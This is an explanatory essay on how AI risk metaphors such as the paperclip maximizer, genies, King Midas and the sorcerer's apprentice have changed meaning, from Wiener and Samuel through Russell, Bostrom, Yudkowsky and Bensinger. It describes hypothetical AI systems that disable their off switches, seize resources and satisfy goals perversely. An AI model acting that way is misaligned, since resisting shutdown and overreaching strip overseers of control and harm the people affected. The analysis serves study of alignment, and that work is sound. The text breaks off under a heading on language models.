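# How the meaning of well-known AI risk metaphors has shifted among researchers

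## What these images are and how their meaning can shift

AI risk metaphors are short stories and pictures that researchers use to explain how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could go wrong. A handful recur. The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, that uses up the rest of the world to get as many paperclips as possible. The literal genie grants a wish exactly as worded but misses the intention behind it. King Midas, in the Greek myth, asks that everything he touches turn to gold, then finds that this includes his food. The shoggoth is a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. Since a 2022 drawing put a smiley mask on one, it has stood for a language model beneath its friendly manner. In the comparison with ants, a superintelligence might treat people the way builders treat ants when they pave over an anthill,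 without any ill will.

Each image began as shorthand for a particular claim. People now use several of them to make a different claim, sometimes one that the image's originator rejects. Meaning drift is a change over time in the claim that people use an image or term to make. It differs from a change in which images are popular. For example, Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025) compares lists of metaphors for 2024 and 2025, in which crystal balls and oracles give way to funhouse mirrors and snake oil. Each of those images could have kept its meaning throughout.

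### Why researchers came to argue this way

Engineers learn how a wing fails by bending wings until they snap. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) points out that nobody can ethically run an equivalent test when the failure might harm a whole civilization. Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making capable systems pursue goals that people can accept, therefore work from sparse and indirect evidence. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external stress test of its central claim. A sample of ten papers with a single coder cannot settle much, but it suggests that such checks are uncommon.

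Theory has not filled the gap. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a note on the research problems of a group named Dovetail, takes its title from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. It says that alignment researchers roughly agree on which problems matter but share no set of concepts, theories and methods for solving them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also finds no concrete theory of human values in the field, only assumptions from economics that turn alignment into a question about utility. That borrowing may partly explain why the field's best-known image is a maximizer. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) calls for more theory of how training data shapes a model's behaviour, but even this argument relies on an analogy to the Industrial Revolution, when tinkerers built engines first and needed thermodynamics later to make them safe.

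The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes a case where analogy may be the only way to answer a question. Archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru and had no one to ask about them, so they looked at living Peruvian potters, who use such marks to show whose pot is whose. Early writers on superintelligence were in much the same position because they had no such machine to examine. Later writers also had real systems to study. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave rough weights to three guides to future AI: 4 for current machine learning, 3 for the study of complex systems, and 2 for thought experiments. Steinhardt thought it was also defensible to give thought experiments twice as much weight as current systems, but not five times as much.

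Some critics think the field never moved on. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that believers in AI catastrophe have no central unifying argument. It says the nearest thing to one is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is entirely fiction. Mechanize is an AI company with a stake in the dispute, but it is fair to ask what the allegories are supposed to prove. Answering that question requires some vocabulary.

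### The concepts behind the images

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a maximizer takes the action with the highest expected number. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, makes the function linear in the number of paperclips times the seconds that each one lasts. If clip $i$ lasts $t_i$ seconds, then $U = \sum_i t_i$. If all clips last equally long, the agent prefers a 1 percent chance of 20,000 clips to a certain 100, because the gamble yields 200 on average. The formula assigns no positive or negative value to people, and much of the image's force comes from that omission.

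The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent system could have such a goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. On this view, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no probability that anyone will build such a system. Bostrom cautioned in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a system a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Bostrom separately claimed that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human values.

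Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. For example, a machine that counts grains of sand and one that computes digits of pi both do better if nobody switches them off. Bostrom objected to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's term "basic AI drives" because "drive" suggests an inner urge that the argument does not need. He pointed out that people with all sorts of aims file tax returns, because not filing brings trouble that would interfere with most of those aims, yet nobody would say they have a "drive" to file taxes. The thesis also has exceptions. An agent would usually protect its present goals from alteration, but it might change them if doing so let others trust its promises.

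*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced two further terms that distinguish where a goal can go wrong. Outer alignment is the match between the goal that designers specify or reward and what they want. Inner alignment is the match between that specified goal and the one the trained system ends up with. In the paper's example, designers reward an agent for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may then head for the red objects. This would be an inner alignment failure, because the agent learned the wrong goal even though the designers rewarded the right one.

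A small change to the maze example produces an outer alignment failure. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to get out but rewarded it for reaching any door, including cupboard doors. An agent that learned this reward perfectly would still not do what they wanted. This is called objective misspecification, which means giving a system a goal that leaves out or distorts something its makers care about. Hubinger and colleagues used "inner alignment" only for systems that search through options to find those that best meet an objective of their own. Others use the term more broadly, for any trained system whose goal differs from the one it was trained on.

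The remaining terms describe language models. A base model is a network trained only to predict text. Asked for the capital of France, it may reply with four more quiz questions, since questions on web pages often come in lists. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. The persona is the character that the model then presents in conversation, such as a patient helper who refers to itself as "I". Researchers disagree about how much the base model contributes to that character. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that training on human text already yields something that understands human values "fairly innately". Bostrom's sand-counter gained no such understanding from human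 text.

### How an analogy carries a claim across

An analogy compares a source, which the listener knows, with a target, which the listener does not. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) uses a plumbing system as the source and an electric circuit as the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument as follows: the source is like the target in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target plausibly has that feature, or one like it. The known similarities are called the positive analogy, and the known differences are called the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share.

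In the ant comparison, the large gap in ability belongs to the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes the fact that people design AI systems, whereas ants did not design people. Indifference, which the speaker wants to carry across, starts out in the neutral analogy. The comparison can make indifference seem worth taking seriously, but it cannot show that an AI would be indifferent. A listener who thinks that designing a mind gives some control over what it cares about has a reason to resist that conclusion.

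Listeners can also take from a metaphor something that the speaker never intended. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) reports that people prefer to map whole systems of connected relations, above all causal ones, rather than isolated facts. They then fill in what is missing from the target, and what they add may be false. The bare paperclip image has such a gap because it does not explain why the goal is paperclips, and a factory owner who orders paperclips would fill it. If Gentner's account is right, listeners should tend to adopt the factory version even when nobody has told it to them.

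Surface likeness also affects which analogies people use. In an experiment by Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino that Gentner describes, participants had to argue for a course of action by analogy with films they had seen. Seventy percent drew on a film when the scenario resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying structure matched. The experiment measured which stories come to mind, not how people misread them, so it is only indirect evidence about AI images. Still, it suggests that people will use the shoggoth image when a chatbot looks monstrous, whether or not the original point applies.

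An image may also combine several features. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of metaphors and analogies in AI policy, puts the shoggoth under "alien", one of its 55 comparisons, and treats the two words as near-synonyms. The entry lists inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception. These are three separate claims about a language model, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Authors can reduce the risk by saying how much readers should rely on a comparison. Hubinger and colleagues likened training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet some people choose to have no children. In a footnote they called this "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but said they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* says a comparison with cigarettes can show a techno-optimist that some technologies do more harm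 than good, but misleads anyone who takes it as the main support for a conclusion about AI. However, people who repeat a comparison rarely include such qualifications, especially those made in footnotes.

### Four kinds of drift

One kind of drift changes which failure an image illustrates. Many readers took the paperclip maximizer to be a machine that someone had told to make paperclips, which is an outer failure. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant it to illustrate an inner failure, in which the designers aimed at some other goal and the system ended up with one that looks arbitrary to people. LessWrong's wiki has accordingly renamed its entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, and describes an AI that fills the universe with molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. The two versions have the same outcome but call for different remedies, because more careful instructions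 would help with the outer failure but not with a goal that training produced by accident.

Drift also occurs when people mistake an illustration for a forecast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), few philosophers object to using imagined cases to clarify a complicated idea, but they disagree about using them to learn what the world is like. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that "one can easily conceive of" an AI with a goal like making paperclips. Someone who reads this as a prediction may object that no stationery company will ever build a superintelligence, which is probably true but doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. The same mistake can also lead someone to believe a catastrophe will happen because of a story that only showed it was conceivable.

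Third, an image can be applied to a new target. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, discusses an essay in which the novelist Charles Stross applied the paperclip maximizer to companies. Nielsen (2026), in *Is AI the Paperclip?*, quotes the writer Nicholas Carr, who reads the story as a fable about people who strip the world of resources to build AI. Both versions keep the moral about pursuing a single aim at the expense of everything else, but the pursuer is no longer a machine, and neither version makes any claim about what goals a trained network would acquire.

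Finally, people can keep the image and reverse its moral. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". Making Science Public describes a similar reversal of the sorcerer's apprentice, the story of a novice who loses control of his spell. Some people now call AI "the apprentice's sorcerer", which puts it in the master's place. The kinds of drift can also combine. Arun introduces the maximizer as a thought experiment about poorly specified AI, so its meaning had changed from an inner to an outer failure before the reversal.

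### What counts as evidence of drift

To show that a metaphor's meaning has changed, one needs to know what it meant before. The best evidence is a dated text, which records the words an author used at the time. An author's later account is weaker evidence, because memory is unreliable and the author may by then be defending a position. Later accounts can also use terms that didn't exist when the original was written. Bostrom wrote about paperclips in 2003, but Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "inner alignment" in 2019, so the claim that the image was always about inner alignment puts an old idea into newer language. The claim may still be accurate, since people often have an idea before they have a name for it. An early text in which the goal arises by accident and nobody asks for paperclips would support it.

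Wiki entries show how their editors explained an image at the time of editing, but they are poor evidence of what anyone meant by it two decades earlier. The LessWrong entry on the paperclip maximizer has an edit date of October 2025, and a version of the squiggle entry is dated April 2023. Summaries by outsiders have a similar limitation. Making Science Public credits Bostrom with the paperclip maximizer in 2003 and glosses it as "when AI runs amok", which shows how one reader understood it in 2025.

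The earliest known text to use an image shows only that the image existed by then, because people may have used it in conversation for years beforehand. A single text also cannot show how common a reading of the image was. Measuring that requires counts or surveys, so a remark that "most people" misunderstand the paperclip maximizer is not enough evidence, even when it comes from the image's inventor.

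## The sorcerer's apprentice, the monkey's paw and King Midas

The oldest images in AI risk are easy to trace through dated texts. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), had used folk tales to warn about automation by 1949. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had used King Midas for a similar warning by 2014. The characters in these stories do not all make the same mistake, though people now tend to give all the stories the same moral, "be careful what you wish for".

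### Three different mistakes

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), a sorcerer goes out and leaves a boy to fill a water butt. The boy half remembers a spell and uses it to make a broom fetch the water, which it does well. When the butt overflows, he cannot recall the words that stop the broom, and he is close to drowning by the time his master returns. The boy got the water he wanted and asked for. His mistake was to start something he didn't know how to stop. He could also have given a better order, such as "fill the butt and then stop", but if he had known the stopping words, the bad order would have led to nothing worse than a wet floor.

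In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), a dried paw grants three wishes to each of three owners. A father wishes for £200. His son is then killed by machinery at the factory where he works, and the company, admitting no responsibility, sends the family £200. The parents wish him back, but when something knocks at the door, the father uses the last wish to make it go away. His first wish specified a sum but not what he was unwilling to lose for it. The paw isn't neutral, though, because its maker, as the writer Arbesman recounts, wanted to show that fate rules people's lives and that those who interfere with it come to grief. A paw that merely granted wishes literally might have supplied the £200 harmlessly, for example through a gift from a forgotten uncle.

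Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, which leaves him "unable to eat", as the careers charity 80,000 Hours puts it in its introduction to an interview with Russell. His mistake is to wish for gold without thinking about anything else he needs. Nobody tricks him, and he hasn't forgotten the words to stop the spell, as the apprentice has. In Ovid's version, the god who granted the wish lets him wash it off in a river, a second chance that neither the father in "The Monkey's Paw" nor most imagined users of a superintelligence can count on.

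### Wiener's two worries

In 1949 the *New York Times* asked Wiener for an article on the coming machine age, but never ran it. A researcher found a draft in the MIT archives in 2012, and *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) published excerpts. The draft already uses the monkey's paw. Wiener expected machines to do what people ask and not what they "ought to ask", since people with great power are more likely to use it stupidly than intelligently. Separately, he warned that every degree of independence in a machine that learns is a degree of "possible defiance of our wishes". The draft is good evidence of what Wiener thought, but it stayed in the archive for six decades and cannot have shaped how others used the image in that time.

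Later writers quote Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article based on a lecture from December 1959. It opens by attacking the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, from which people concluded that they could always step in and change its course. Wiener replied that people may be able to understand everything a machine does "sooner or later", but that this may be long after the machine has finished. He gave the example of a driver with good brakes who still hits a wall because his senses and reflexes are too slow.

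Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he doesn't sense his body's position. Such an operator might have a working off switch and not know when to use it. Wiener wrote that if the sorcerer's apprentice had needed to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before he found it. The comparison is slightly inexact, since the boy can see the flood and knows exactly when to stop the broom, but lacks the means to do so.

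Wiener's other example fits better. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and unsaleable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes $r$ bottles a day, the owner can sell $d$ a day, and he discovers the problem after $T$ days, the unsold stock is $(r-d)T$. A surplus of 10,000 bottles a day for 180 days leaves him with 1.8 million. The daily surplus results from the badly chosen purpose, while $T$ depends on how often he checks. Checking the warehouse every week would have limited the unsold stock to 70,000 bottles, but if he had programmed the factory to make only what it could sell, there would have been none, however rarely he checked.

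One worry is that people put the wrong purpose into the machine, and the other is that it acts too fast for them to stop it. These worries call for different remedies, but Wiener joined them in a single conditional sentence. If we use a machine that acts so quickly and irrevocably that we lack the information to step in, he wrote, then we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In the next part of the article, headed "Time Scales", he named the difference in speed between people and machines as one of the chief causes of danger.

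Four years later, Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) told the stories at greater length and put more weight on the purpose. Wiener now wrote that magic is dangerous because it takes a request literally and ignores both what the person meant and what they "should have asked for". These are different problems, because more careful wording would help someone who failed to say what they meant but not someone who said exactly what they meant and was foolish to want it. Midas's case is hard to classify because he said "everything" and seems to have meant it at that moment.

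Wiener feared that military planners would make the father's mistake. He suspected that both superpowers were considering using learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. There had never been a nuclear war between two armed sides, so such machines would have to learn from war games. A machine that plays to win under the rules of the game will pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless its programmers include survival in the definition of victory.

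The book still discusses the worry about stopping in time, but in terms of feedback. People usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back when it looks wrong. Wiener thought catastrophe much more likely when a machine does all this checking internally and nobody can inspect the process until it is finished. He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over. He also doubted that "failsafe" devices would be enough, since engineers can make a machine fail harmlessly only when they have already recognised the danger.

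Wiener had a remedy for some tasks, though he didn't present it as a general one. He saw no prospect of reducing good translation to formal rules, so he wanted an expert translator to teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher does, and to choose among the versions it offered. He proposed the same for medical diagnosis. On this view, people who cannot write down the purpose should stay close enough to the work to correct it.

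### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers, and Wiener used learning programs of this kind as evidence. Samuel replied to him in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that it derives from those by the programmer's rules.

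Samuel's point about will is fair, but it leaves most of Wiener's argument unanswered. A bottle factory can bankrupt its owner without a will of its own. Midas's intention was also "specified in advance", and the magic added nothing to it, so Samuel's description of a computer is close to a description of the problem. His objection has some force against Wiener's remark in the 1960 article that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, because that comparison suggests a machine with purposes of its own.

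Samuel was right that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, if he meant that every move follows from the program and its inputs, and Wiener had not denied this. But if he meant that the programmer could have predicted what the machine would do, his own program is a counterexample. It began beating him quite early on, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. Wiener said that learning programs needed 10 to 20 hours to outplay their programmers. Such a program scores positions by weighing factors like captured pieces and mobility, then adjusts the weights to match the games it has won. The programmer supplies the rule for adjusting the weights but not the resulting weights. Samuel's reply also doesn't address Wiener's argument about time.

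Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper of Wiener's. He thought the paper level-headed, but wrote that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. This is a reasonable verdict on computers up to 1981, but people could switch those computers off in time, and Wiener was warning about machines that people could not switch off in time. Samuel's account of a calm Wiener who later grew alarmed also fits badly with the 1949 draft, which Samuel had presumably never seen.

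### Russell's King Midas problem

By 2014 the stories had merged. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a short piece for the website Edge, treats the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas as one old story in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The apprentice's story had by then lost the part about stopping in time. Russell also gave the merged story a technical form. When a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k<n$ of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, illustrates the King Midas problem with a household robot that cooks the cat when asked for a high-protein dinner in a house with no meat.

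Suppose Midas has 100 units of effort to divide among gold ($x$), food ($y$) and company ($z$). He values the product $xyz$, because gold is worth nothing to him if he is starving or alone. His machine maximizes only $x$. Every unit it moves from food or company to gold raises its score by one, so it ends at (100, 0, 0), which is worth zero to Midas. An even split would have been worth about 37,000. The table shows some allocations along the way, with equal shares for food and company.

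| Gold, $x$ (what the machine counts) | Food and company, each | Value to Midas, $xyz$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 20,250 |
| 20 | 40 | 32,000 |
| 33⅓ | 33⅓ | about 37,000 |
| 60 | 20 | 24,000 |
| 90 | 5 | 2,250 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

More gold is also good for Midas until it takes up a third of the budget. Someone who tested a weak version of the machine in this range would find nothing wrong with its objective and might well conclude that a stronger version would be even better.

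The result assumes that the three goods compete for one budget and that Midas needs some of each. If he valued the sum $x+y+z$ instead, every split would be worth 100 and the machine could do no harm. If food and company used none of the budget, the machine would have no reason to reduce them. Russell's "often" is therefore accurate. The argument for worrying about very capable systems in particular is that they could find a use for almost anything, which would put more of what people value into the same budget.

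*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions the claim from another side. A machine that wants as many widgets as possible gains by taking over the world, but one that wants exactly 15 could apparently just make 15 and leave everything else alone. Suppose, though, that its utility is $-(v-15)^2$, where $v$ is the number of widgets, and that chance events disturb production. Then

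$$E[-(v-15)^2] = -\mathrm{Var}(v) - (E[v]-15)^2.$$

An ordinary factory that averages 15 with a variance of 4 scores −4. If the machine seized its suppliers and cut the variance to 0.01, it would score −0.01, so it would still have a reason to take control. But it could never gain more than 4 points this way, so a modest penalty for interfering with other people would outweigh the gain. No fixed penalty would restrain a machine whose possible gains have no limit. The modest target therefore seems to reduce the problem without removing it.

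### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Russell's remedy, set out in *Human Compatible* (2019), is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* summarises it in three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. A machine built this way would treat Midas's wish as evidence of what he wants, along with the rest of his behaviour, such as eating dinner.

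The formal version is an assistance game. A person knows the payoffs, while a robot that is supposed to maximise them starts with a probability distribution over what they might be and updates it as the two interact. One result is that the robot has some reason to let people switch it off. Say it is considering a plan that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it proposes the plan and waits, an owner who can tell which case holds will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, which is worth 7 on average. In general, where $U$ is the unknown value of the plan,

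$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0).$$

The advantage of waiting disappears when the robot is already sure whether the plan is good. It also shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner misjudges the plan with probability $e$, whether it is good or bad, waiting is worth $7-10e$. The robot would serve its owner better by not asking if the error rate is above 30 percent. Russell lists further open problems, including how a machine should weigh the preferences of different people and how to keep it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

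### What Russell kept and what he dropped

*Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for a talk (Russell, 2019), quotes Wiener's 1960 sentence from "We had better be quite sure" onwards and puts King Midas next to it. Wiener's article doesn't mention Midas, and the full sentence begins by limiting the warning to machines that people cannot interrupt. Without that condition, the warning applies to all machines.

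Slides have to be short, so this alone doesn't show that Russell had dropped the idea, and part of it survived elsewhere. A Future of Life Institute article on his work quotes a passage that traces the risk to the "potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. The reason people fail to stop the machine changed more. In Wiener's version, they find out too late. In an essay by Russell for BBVA OpenMind, a superintelligent machine takes steps to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve its objective if it is switched off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, and of what Samuel had called a subsidiary intention. Russell's "gorilla problem" is a separate image, about the prospects of a species that shares the world with a more capable one.

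Russell's remedy, like Wiener's translator, is meant to keep information about human purposes reaching the machine while it works, so that nobody has to write it all down at the start. But this works only if people can judge what the machine proposes in the time available. When a decision has to be made in milliseconds, the owner in the off-switch example can do little better than guess, and at an error rate of 50 percent, waiting is worth 2 while acting at once is worth 4. Russell's remedy therefore leaves Wiener's problem of speed unsolved.

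### When the wish is not granted

AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, classes Midas, the apprentice and literal genies as examples of outer misalignment, where the stated goal is the wrong one. In all these stories, some power reliably carries out the request. Wiener assumed much the same of learning machines. In *God and Golem*, a system learns when it changes itself to do better by a given criterion, and he expected a machine set to play for victory to deliver victory "if you get anything at all". The programmer might be surprised by the machine's strategy but not by its goal.

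A trained system may never learn the stated goal. Suppose that Midas's advisers correct the objective to $xyz$ and train a new machine on many budgets, with gold, food and company always costing one unit each. Buying equal amounts always earns the most reward, so a machine that aims for equal amounts behaves the same as one that pursues what Midas values. Then the price of company rises to ten units. With a budget of 100, the best purchase is now 33⅓ each of gold and food and 3⅓ of company, which is worth about 3,700 to Midas. The machine that aims for equal amounts buys 8⅓ of each, worth about 580. This is an inner alignment failure like the one in the maze with red doors, and rewording the wish would not have prevented it, because the wish was already right.

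The same difficulty affects Russell's remedy. His first principle, that the machine should care only about satisfying human preferences, is itself a purpose that someone has to get into the machine. The assistance game assumes that the robot already has this purpose. If training produced a robot that cared about something else, uncertainty about human preferences would not by itself give it a reason to wait for an answer.

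## Genies and wishes

A wish can go wrong because it omits something the wisher cares about, because the genie misunderstands it, or because the genie understands it but does something else. AI researchers have used genies to illustrate all three, and since 2023 they have argued about which one Yudkowsky meant in the field's best-known genie story.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. This person owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device with a tiny time machine inside. The pump resets time with a probability that depends on how things turn out, so only futures that escape a reset ever happen. If an outcome $x$ normally has probability $P(x)$, and the pump resets it with probability $r(x)$, its new probability is

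$$P'(x)=\frac{P(x)\,(1-r(x))}{\sum_y P(y)\,(1-r(y))}.$$

In Yudkowsky's example, the probability of a reset is 99 percent if a fair coin lands heads and 1 percent if it lands tails, so the odds of ending up with tails are 99 to 1.

The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph for its scanners to match to the mother's body, and makes a reset less likely the further the mother gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her a long way. Suppose that without the pump there was a 10 percent chance of a rescuer carrying her 20 metres away and a 0.1 percent chance of an explosion throwing her 200 metres. If the chance of escaping a reset is one in ten million at 20 metres and one in ten thousand at 200 metres, the pump makes the explosion ten times more likely than the rescue, when it would otherwise have been a hundred times less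 likely.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it almost always resets futures in which the user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it, so the pump doesn't reset this future. The safeguard fails much as the off switch does in Russell's essay, except that the pump has no plans and no interest in surviving.

Next the user forbids explosions, and the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky drafts a longer wish that also rules out walls crumbling and someone carrying out her body after the fire. Each patch adds a judgment about one more event, which he compares to programming arithmetic by listing sums one at a time. People also struggle to foresee which patches they need, because they never consider plans they would find appalling. For example, some early biologists expected that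 selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding, but when experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism.

The story depends on the user asking for as much distance as possible. If the user had given the same reset probability to every future in which the mother was outside and alive, and ruled out all others, the pump would have left the acceptable futures in their normal proportions. An ordinary rescue would then have remained far more likely than anything bizarre. Yudkowsky's claim that no wish is safe with such a device therefore goes further than his example supports. He could answer that "outside and alive" includes "horribly burned". He could also answer that this method works only for wishes that ordinary events sometimes fulfil, and nobody knows what a normal way of abolishing old age would look like.

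### How much a safe wish must contain

Yudkowsky opens the post by dividing genies into three kinds. Some are safe to ask to "do what I should wish for", some are unsafe whatever one asks, and the rest are not very powerful or intelligent. He counts the pump among the unsafe ones. A safe genie would have to share the wisher's values, which would make the wish unnecessary.

His reason is that a wish leaves out so much information. The user wants the mother alive, but also healthy and not traumatised. They would let the family dog die to save her, but would not let a stranger die. Yudkowsky also asks about harder choices, such as whether to sacrifice a convicted murderer or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Together, these judgments have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them. A million 1s in a row have a low complexity because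 a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits usually have no description much shorter than themselves. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality" because the complexity of human values, though finite, is not small.

This claim is about what a wish has to contain. It does not imply that a machine would have trouble learning the contents, or even that complexity is what makes alignment hard. If a machine got its goal by drawing bits at random, the chance of hitting a particular 100-bit goal would be about one in $10^{30}$, and for a 1,000-bit goal about one in $10^{301}$. Both chances are so small that simpler values would not help. Complexity matters in practice only if people can partly steer the process and need more control to reach a more complicated target.

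### Golems and perverse instantiation

Someone might answer Yudkowsky by offering the genie a complete moral theory. Muehlhauser and Helm considered this answer in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In their thought experiment, an unstoppable genie will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce exactly throughout the universe. If told that only pleasure matters, it fills the universe with digital minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. In one modern version, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

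John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology think tank, treats the Golem Genie as a way of presenting the argument for AI doom. A reader who commented on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'* found the genie "forced", because people who understood "superoptimizer" would not need it and it would not help anyone else. But the genie adds the assumption that the machine follows instructions literally, as a golem does by definition. The paper's conclusion depends on this assumption as well as on the machine's power, because a very powerful optimiser might still interpret instructions sensibly.

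In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used "genie" as a technical term for a system that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. He distinguished it from an oracle, which answers questions, and a sovereign, which pursues broad goals without further orders. A genie in this sense need not interpret commands literally or be treacherous. Bostrom even considered one that would describe the likely results of a command and ask for confirmation before acting.

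Bostrom used a separate term, perverse instantiation, for satisfying a goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In his examples, a superintelligence told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If it is forbidden to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom added that such an AI may well understand that nobody meant this, but because its goal is to make people happy, it would care what the programmers meant only if that helped it do so.

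### Knowing and caring

Bostrom's remark answers an objection that Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had discussed in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). Bensinger quoted the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who argued that a machine too confused to tell "maximize human pleasure" from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused to threaten anybody. The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

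1. A superintelligence can work out what people mean by a request.
2. A system that can work out what people mean will do what they mean.
3. Therefore a superintelligence will carry out requests as people mean them.

Bensinger accepted the first premise and rejected the second. He argued that a system's knowledge of what people want is part of its picture of the world, and that this knowledge affects what the system pursues only if its goal gives that knowledge a role. For example, a 2017 MIRI research agenda pointed out that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent.

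An obvious remedy is to give the machine the goal of doing what people mean. Bensinger's argument against relying on this runs as follows:

1. Programmers must set the goal of an early "seed" system before it can understand them.
2. They do not fully understand human values themselves, so the goal they write will probably contain mistakes.
3. As the system improves itself, it judges each change by the goal it already has.
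4. So by the time it understands what they meant, it has no reason to adopt that as its goal.

An instruction such as "become friendly once you know what that means" does not solve the problem, because somebody must still encode "friendly" for a machine that does not yet know the word. Bensinger conceded that programmers could succeed by making the system care about their true intentions, but he thought this would amount to solving the whole problem. In hindsight, the weak point is the assumption in step 1 that the machine gains understanding late.

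The essay's title has two possible meanings. In the argument above, the genie cares intensely about the goal it received but not about what the programmers intended by it. Under the other meaning, it doesn't care about the assigned goal either, because training gave it a different one. Bensinger wrote that a real wish machine would heed commands, if at all, in whatever way best fitted its own values, which is consistent with both meanings. But most of the essay is about a machine that faithfully pursues a flawed goal, so people who cite the title as a statement about inner alignment have changed its emphasis.

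### The dispute over language models

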